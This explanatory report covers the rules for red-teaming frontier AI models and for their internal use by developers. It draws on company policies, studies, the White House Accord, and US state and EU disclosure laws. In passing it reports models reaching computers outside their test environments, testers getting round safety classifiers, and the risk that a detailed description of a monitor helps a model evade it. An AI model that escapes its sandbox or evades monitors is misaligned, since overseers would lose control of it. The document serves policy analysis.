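# Publication and secrecy of the rules for red-teaming and internal use of AI models

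## What are the rules for testing and internal use, and who can read them?

Companies that build advanced AI models attack their own models to find out how they fail before somebody else does. They also use new models internally, often before anyone outside the company can. Their rules cover who may attack a model, on which computers and with which protections switched off, and what employees may do with an unreleased model. Governments that test models write similar rules. Anyone can read some of these rules on company websites, but only a small group of staff or officials can read others.

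Take one test. A developer has finished training a model and has not released it. Five employees receive a version that does not refuse requests, running on a network with no route to the internet, and they spend a week trying to get it to break into servers that the company has set up as targets. Before anyone types a prompt, somebody has to settle a few things:

- Who approves the test, and who can call it off?
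- Which version of the model do the testers get, and which safeguards are off?
- Which machines may the testers and the model attack, and by what means?
- Who watches while the test runs?
- What ends it?
- Who hears about the result, and who hears if something goes wrong?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the practices it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the testers verify that configuration before every evaluation. Beforehand, they have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.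 They also check that the task is solvable, because a model that faces an impossible task tends to look for other ways through and may act on targets it isn't permitted to. During the run, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the limits of the exercise, the monitor alerts a human and ends the run.

The practices include little detail about approval. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the outside evaluator work out whether they can reliably catch and stop a run that goes wrong, but the post names no person or committee that signs off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes approval more fully. A model at OpenAI needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The company may take these decisions to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee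 of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions.

### The terms

Red-teaming means authorised attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer learns of a weakness before others exploit it. The term comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity specialists borrowed it for simulated attacks on a particular computer system. The meaning is looser in AI, where many people use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 for people from universities, government and industry. Participants broadly agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods and that it had no settled best practices.

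That looseness matters to anyone writing a rule, because safeguards must be on when they are being tested but usually off for a test of raw ability. CSET suggested that a test of safeguards should perhaps always include a copy of the model without them for comparison, in which case a single exercise would need permission to use both versions. Whatever the set-up, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but can't prove that there are none.

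The red team may be the developer's own staff or outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms among the outsiders, and says that internal teams do the work where intellectual property or legal considerations make outside testing impractical.

People in the field often call a model "helpful-only" if it lacks the refusals and filters of the public version. These safeguards sit partly in the model, which is trained to turn down certain requests, and partly in separate programs called classifiers, which read the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, block requests for malware. The company gives cyber testers models with those protections reduced because refusals would prevent them from accurately measuring what the model can do.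 *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a helpful-only image generator as one trained purely to produce good images on request, with no refusals, watermarks or prompt filters.

"Without safeguards" is a matter of degree. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four grades of access: an early snapshot with no protections, a version with some, a version with protections both in the model and around it, and the finished product. The early snapshot can reveal basic abilities, but it is clumsy to use and differs from anything the public will get. The finished product is exactly what users get, so testers may find a problem only after users could have found it. A rule that permits testing "without safeguards" but doesn't specify the version only partly answers the second question on the list.

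Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, whether or not the public can use it. OpenAI separates research, in which staff train, test and use models inside sandboxes, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. An employee using the same model can therefore fall under different rules depending on where it runs. Internal use is extensive. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported in July 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

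METR argues for rules on testing and internal use because a model can be dangerous before release. Thieves may steal it, an insider may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing just before release can't prevent harm that an insider or the model has already done.

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer does when it finds them. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The act requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers internal use, among other subjects. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when this is mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model. Giving an unreleased model to an outside red team is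 therefore not deployment, and does not trigger the public report that the act requires when a new model is deployed.

Developers usually put that report in a system card, the account of tests and safeguards that they publish with a model. Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might choose to disclose about red-teaming: which versions the testers saw and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. These details describe what testers did rather than what they were allowed to do.

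Test scope is the set of systems, targets and actions that a test permits. It also sets the limits of any safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith within those limits. When the model under test can act on its own, it needs to be given the scope just as the testers do. Anthropic therefore wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, always as orders ("You should not access the internet") and never as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In the incidents that led to this advice, Claude's instructions included the false claim that it had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt whether the systems it reached were real.

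The scope of a red-teaming exercise can also be too narrow to address the concern that prompted it. CSET points out that most red-teaming tests a model by itself, while the harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, also depends on the attacker's skill and the network under attack.

### Four layers of rules

The rules for a test like the one on the isolated network are spread across several documents, or several parts of one, so people arguing about whether to publish them can easily have different rules in mind.

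The general policy contains the developer's commitments, such as testing each new model for cyber ability or reviewing every model before using it internally. OpenAI's stated view that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access falls into this category.

The operating procedure turns commitments into steps that staff can follow. They check that the network is sealed, keep the access keys outside the sandbox, start the monitor and know whom to call. The procedure also includes the written instructions for outside testers. According to Ahmad and colleagues, these instructions may describe the model and its existing safeguards, the priority risk areas and how to record findings, though testers looking for unknown risks often get open-ended instructions.

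A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government changes how it treats a model. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to break into well-defended networks unaided needs stronger security before staff may use it widely. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, provides for a classified benchmarking process to determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and is therefore subject to a voluntary review before release.

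Test content consists of the prompts, tasks, target machines and correct answers used in a test. It tends to remain useful after the test ends. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the developer turns good attacks by human testers into automated evaluations that it can run on later models.

The table shows who usually sees each layer. It describes the common case among large developers, and companies depart from it in both directions.

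| Layer | The public | A regulator or auditor | Invited testers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General policy | Yes, at times with redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operating procedure | Seldom, and in part | Auditors by agreement; regulators rarely | The instructions for their own test | Those who run or supervise the test |
| Capability thresholds | A developer's own, in outline; the US government's benchmarking, no | A developer's own, in more detail by agreement | A developer's own, as published, or more if the test needs it | Those who assess models |
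| Test content | A few examples in system cards | Auditors by agreement | Their own attacks, and any tasks they receive | The team that runs the test |

Regulators and auditors share a column, but they currently see very different amounts of information. In California, the largest developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, so the summaries stay confidential. Transformer found that one adviser at the office is assigned to review them.

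Auditors invited by a company may read far more than the state does, on terms the company helped to write. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get access to model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, as each evaluation requires. Anthropic has promised its own "embedded evaluators" access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that the companies keep considerable control over what these outsiders examine and what reaches the public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication.

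### Three kinds of secrecy

Outsiders may be unable to read a rule because a government has classified it, a contract keeps it confidential, or trade secret law protects it. Of the three, classification is the only one reserved to governments.

*Classified National Security Information* (2009), the White House executive order that sets out the American classification system, lets an official classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must fall into one of the listed categories, which include vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. Finally, the official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, correspond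 to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage. A reader needs official clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, and anyone who fails to protect the information may face criminal, civil or administrative sanctions.

A private company has no authority to classify its own rules, and a manual it writes for its own staff is ordinarily not owned or controlled by the government. If the company stamps the manual "confidential", it is using the word in its everyday sense. But if a government contractor writes something that it believes needs classification, it must protect the document and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The staff of a developer that helps an agency design a cyber test could therefore be barred from further discussing part of their work.

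A developer can use a contract to make confidentiality a condition of employment or of access to a model. The contract can cover any of the four layers, whether or not disclosure would hurt anyone. The White House order of 2026 also makes federal access to developers' unreleased models subject to nondisclosure requirements. The law sets some limits on confidentiality contracts. In California, a developer of the most advanced models may not use one to stop certain employees from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it may not cover a tester whom a company hires by the job.

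Information can be a trade secret without an official's approval or a signed agreement. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it. A rival breaks the law by stealing the information or getting it from an employee bound to keep it secret, but not by working it out independently or through reverse engineering. A large set of test tasks that took experts months to write could plausibly meet both conditions. It is harder to see how a competitor would gain from learning which committee approves internal use, although a company might claim that it would.

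METR holds that because developers impose risks on the public, the public deserves to know how they are addressing them, even if some details about the models stay secret. CSET also calls for more openness, but grants that companies have understandable reasons for keeping the details of their testing private, including proprietary data and the security risk of revealing how they look for vulnerabilities. The dispute is over how far down the four layers publication should go, and who should read the rest.

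## What do AI developers publish about their own rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published more of their operating procedures in the second half of 2026, after their models reached outside computers during tests. Most of that detail concerns the protections around a model. The companies say less about which employees may use an unreleased model or who can ask for a version without safeguards.

### Red-teaming

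OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), sorts dangerous abilities by two thresholds, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the rule covers models that nobody outside the company has used.

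Whether safeguards are sufficient is a matter of judgement. OpenAI explained when it announced the revised Preparedness Framework that its Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the model's safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, thought the revised framework was clearly better than the old one. But he objected in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, and he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

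OpenAI describes its procedures in more detail in its November 2026 post on managing risk. It has teams of its strongest models attack its own containment by trying to reach the live internet, get past security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, the company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, through a system it calls the Control Room. A tester would need more detail to know when to give that order.

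Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators, which include a sealed sandbox and monitored runs, come closer to instructions that a tester could follow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also let David Rein of METR spend three weeks red-teaming part of the system that monitors its in-house agents, and that he found several new vulnerabilities. According to the same paper, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

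*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16 companies, found that Google and Meta had published less about their red-teaming than OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google and Meta had both documented internal and external red-teaming, but neither had shown that its red-teaming covered every risk on the government's list or reported on the adversarial tests it used to decide whether a model was fit for release. OpenAI and Anthropic had done both. The study doesn't cover xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, xAI did sign separate commitments that included sufficient transparency towards outsiders as an aim.

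Developers have sometimes published even their reports on finished tests late or not at all. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Until Google published its results, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

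### Models without safeguards

Anthropic's evaluator practices apply to organisations that run tests, so they don't determine who inside Anthropic may use a model with reduced safeguards for other work. The four grades of access in OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red-teaming help a developer choose which version of a model to use in a test, but they aren't rules about who gets which version.

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and a helpful-only model departs from them by design. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. CNA's report doesn't mention unreleased or specialised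 models. A helpful-only model can hardly minimise harm in the way the public version is supposed to, so a reader would need to know which parts of the Model Spec still apply to it.

Anthropic was more explicit when it published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It said that the document was for its mainline, general-access models, and that some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit it. This exception may well be necessary for cyber tests, but it means outsiders can't learn from the published constitution how such a model should behave, or what should replace the rules that don't apply.

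### Staff use of unreleased models

OpenAI's published rules on internal use mostly concern what the model may do and how the company monitors it. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. According to the IT之家 summary, employees can give internal models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI looks for attempts to get around security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

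Charnock and colleagues point to further documents from OpenAI. The company has described how it monitors internal coding agents and what its Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams do. It has also published a policy on how employees can raise concerns. Its Preparedness Framework applies to any internal system of agents that substantially advances the frontier of capability.

Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal deployment. This disclosure is unusually concrete because it gives both the step and its length, but it covers only one model, and outsiders can't infer from it that the next model will get the same 24 hours. Anthropic also reported that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and that staff had a fourfold productivity gain on average.

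Outside assessments have covered more of this area than the developers' own publications. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a report it published in May 2026. Charnock and colleagues call the report the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across companies.

### Scores on the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team models internally and with independent experts. The companies promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias.

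Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. A company earned a point only if it had published sufficient evidence itself by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

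The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average across the three red-teaming indicators was 35%, and six companies scored zero on all three. Seven companies had documented internal red-teaming and eight had documented external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they covered all the listed risks. The table gives the scores of the four signatories discussed above and the average for all 16 companies.

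| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
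| Research on societal risks | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The average score for protecting them is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results, because Palantir has a score of zero in the text and full marks in the table. The 92% score for marking AI-made content is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

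A low score shows that a company published too little, but it doesn't prove that the company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required publication. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that a company may have security reasons to say nothing about its weights. But each indicator on weights was met by at least one company, so they think others could probably say more without revealing anything useful. They also single out a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken on each.

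The study gives less information about rules than about activity, because a company could earn full marks for red-teaming without publishing who approves a test or when it must stop. None of the 30 indicators covers the use of unreleased models in general. The two closest concern who can access the weights. One is a programme to detect insider threats, which only Anthropic had documented among the four companies in the table. The other is restricting access to staff whose jobs require it, which only OpenAI and Google had documented.

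Wang and colleagues based their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers each year on 100 indicators. They say the index covers the resources used to build a model, its capabilities and risks, and its distribution and impact in society. Internal use is not listed as a separate category.

### A proposal for internal use

Charnock and colleagues at MATS Research in Berkeley tried to fill that gap with a list of 15 disclosures. They count a model as internally deployed if it carries out tasks that materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. A model that customers can also use still counts. Most earlier papers covered only models that outsiders couldn't use, which would leave out a public model that also helps to train its successor.

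| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to the public ones; their scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; their share of the computing power the company uses to run models internally; where their abilities diverge from those of public models |
| Usage | The kinds of task they do; how long they run without human steering; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how |
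| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place; how the developer has stress-tested them; scores on tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for employees; which model behaviours the developer watches for and how it plans to respond; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

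If developers published information on their models' capabilities, outsiders could follow progress that they otherwise see only at release. For example, a company that moves computing power towards internal use may be automating more of its research. Details of how models are used would indicate how much damage an internal accident could do, since a model that edits the training pipeline unsupervised for days can pass errors or sabotage to its successors. If developers described their safeguards, outside experts could look for weaknesses in them. A list of prohibited uses would show whether the developer had considered, say, a model that changes its own weights.

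Each category also carries risks for the company. Figures on computing power could reveal its research strategy or spur rivals to speed up, and a precise description of a monitor could help an attacker, or the model itself, to evade it. The paper therefore separates alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards meant to catch violations, because details of the safeguards are more likely to reveal specific vulnerabilities. It also identifies subtler risks in disclosures about governance. A company that must publish unfavourable findings may look less hard for them, and a company with weak rules may point to a rival whose rules are weaker.

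One proposal is to publish in two tiers. The public would get a high-level report, redacted where even a summary would reveal too much, while regulators and trusted evaluators such as METR would get the details confidentially. The proposal favors a standalone report over a section in a system card, because a system card appears only with a release and would miss internal work unrelated to that model. A new report would be due after 90 days or whenever internal use changed significantly, whichever came sooner. The fixed interval is easy to enforce. The second trigger catches changes between reports, but it depends on developers to notice and admit them. The proposal leaves the definition of "significant change" to later work, though it mentions one candidate, a change that invalidates the developer's published safety case, which is its argument, backed by evidence, that its use of a model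 is safe.

Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

- the concerning behaviours that a developer monitors, and its planned responses
- the ways in which internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safeguards in place
- the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews, and the method of review

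They argue that developers already disclose much of this or will have to. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, signatories report serious incidents throughout a model's life, which overlaps with the first item. They concede that publishing the fourth could expose gaps in oversight, so it may belong in private reports to regulators.

The short list of four priorities omits prohibited uses, staff rules and access. If developers adopted only that list, outsiders would learn a good deal about the models and their safeguards, but little about what employees may do with the models. Even the full list has no separate entry for models without safeguards, though its items on access and prohibited uses could cover them. The authors admit that readers can't easily check a developer's answers, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written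 record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic for figures that nobody outside the company can see, such as the share of changes that humans review.

### When the rules change

A published rule helps outsiders only if they can tell when it changes. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework "a living document", and revised it substantially in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed the risk of persuasion and manipulation from the framework and said it would address that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but under the revision it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

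Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out another change, which the company had left off its list of revisions. He said the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. Dropping the requirement matters because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Both versions were public, so readers could check his claim by comparing them.

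In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so a reader who wants to know the company's rules needs both documents.

By August OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. OpenAI had good reasons to revise the framework, since an unreleased model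 had accessed external systems during internal testing. But outsiders most need a full list of what the company has dropped when it revises its rules as a model approaches the highest threshold.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors.

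The rewritten policy sets stricter reporting requirements for Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues note that the company's Risk Reports are to cover internally deployed models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. In an accompanying roadmap, Anthropic commits to centralised logs for detecting concerning behaviour and security threats. METR has since published a review of the first Risk Report's section on the automation of research. Outsiders may now learn more about Anthropic's internal models, but the company also has more freedom to continue developing them.

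### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. It is a single page of commitments, with a second page for the signatures. The companies promise four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
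- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and ensures that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of the others

The first layer bears most directly on testing. It requires each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the wording followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments. The text does not define what counts as unintended when a company has told a model to attack something, so a test scope has to define it.

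Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't specify a testing method or a common auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

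The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

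The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the controls must monitor alignment around "critical areas", which the parties have not yet fully defined. A company could therefore meet the January deadline with a standard based on its own interpretation of the term. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the 2023 commitments. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report publicly on what they had done, for example after six months.

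Neither the Accord nor the December milestones require the signatories to publish their control standards. The companies must announce a process by the end of December and have the standards in place a month later. The auditors report their findings to the board committee. California still separately requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a company may choose to include its new standards in it. Otherwise the public may learn that the standards exist but be unable to read them.

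## What must developers disclose by law, and what may they withhold?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. New York will impose the same duty from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. None of the three states requires a company to publish the instructions its staff and testers follow, so a company can describe its approach in general terms and withhold the exact rules. The European Union requires companies to disclose more documents to a regulator but fewer to the public.

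### Three similar state laws

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. An amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Assembly's version of the amendment, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original text with one close to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as a common state model.

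All three apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model the developer built on. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Other frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents, but they don't need a framework. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore keep all its rules on internal use private, even if its model were as capable as a large developer's.

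A large developer's framework has to describe its approach to ten subjects. Four of them come close to the rules for testing and internal use:

- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally"
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it secures the weights of unreleased models
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

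The list mentions neither red-teaming nor models without safeguards. It is also limited to catastrophic risk, which the acts define as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. A company has no clear duty to mention a rule it makes to prevent a smaller accident, such as a model defacing somebody's website during a test.

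Large developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company can relax a rule up to 30 days before telling the public.

When a large developer deploys a new model, its published report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Readers learn which tests took place, but the acts don't require developers to disclose what the testers were permitted to do.

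### What a company may black out

All three states allow redaction on the same grounds. A developer may remove material when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years.

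These grounds for withholding fit some rules better than others. A company could plausibly say that describing how it seals its test network would help an attacker, but it could hardly say the same about disclosing that a second employee approves each test.

The developer itself judges whether a redaction is necessary. California's act names no official to check redactions before publication or receive the full text afterwards. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a published document doesn't comply with the act, but to show that a redaction was unnecessary, the state would first have to find out what the developer removed.

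According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, New York's original law let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read the unredacted safety protocol on request, and required the developer to keep it for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The amended text keeps a five-year retention period but drops the officials' right of access. Illinois gives an outside auditor, rather than an official, the right to read the unredacted documents.

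### Internal use goes to the state in confidence

California requires developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, and New York and Illinois have copied this requirement. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it. None of the three acts lists what a summary must contain.

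California's SB 53 exempts these summaries, along with incident reports and reports from employees, from the state's Public Records Act, so the public can't get them through records requests. It also limits access within the office to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature's stated reason is that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

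Illinois expressly exempts the summaries from its Freedom of Information Act. New York intends to do the same, but the Assembly text seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone who wanted the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. The argument would probably fail, because the act also requires the state to collect them confidentially and restrict access.

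New York's law is more permissive than California's about sharing the internal-use summaries with other parts of government. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may pass them on, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's act expressly lets officials share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision doesn't cover the internal-use summaries.

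The public will get some information about incidents from annual state reports. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois' by January 2029. The incident data in all three will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn that several developers lost control of a model, but not which developers or which rules had failed.

### The European approach

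The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must test it adversarially, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. It must also write technical documentation, including a detailed description of any red-teaming, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

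The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which appeared in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs its safety and security chapter writes a framework, gives the AI Office access to the unredacted text, and files a report on each model. It publishes summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove from the summaries anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require it to describe or justify what it removes.

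The EU act only partly covers internal use, because its duties apply to models on the European market. A recital excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Code partly closes this gap for models that a company plans to market, because signatories also assess those models' risks during development.

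| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit | 2 August 2025 |
| The public receives | Framework; report with each new model | The same | The same, with a summary of the audit and a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary |
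| Only an authority receives | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | The same | The same | Technical documentation; incident reports; under the Code, the full framework and model reports |
| Must the developer justify redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How long must it keep the full text? | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus 5 years | Under the Code, 10 years after the model reaches the market |
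| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One rule under four laws

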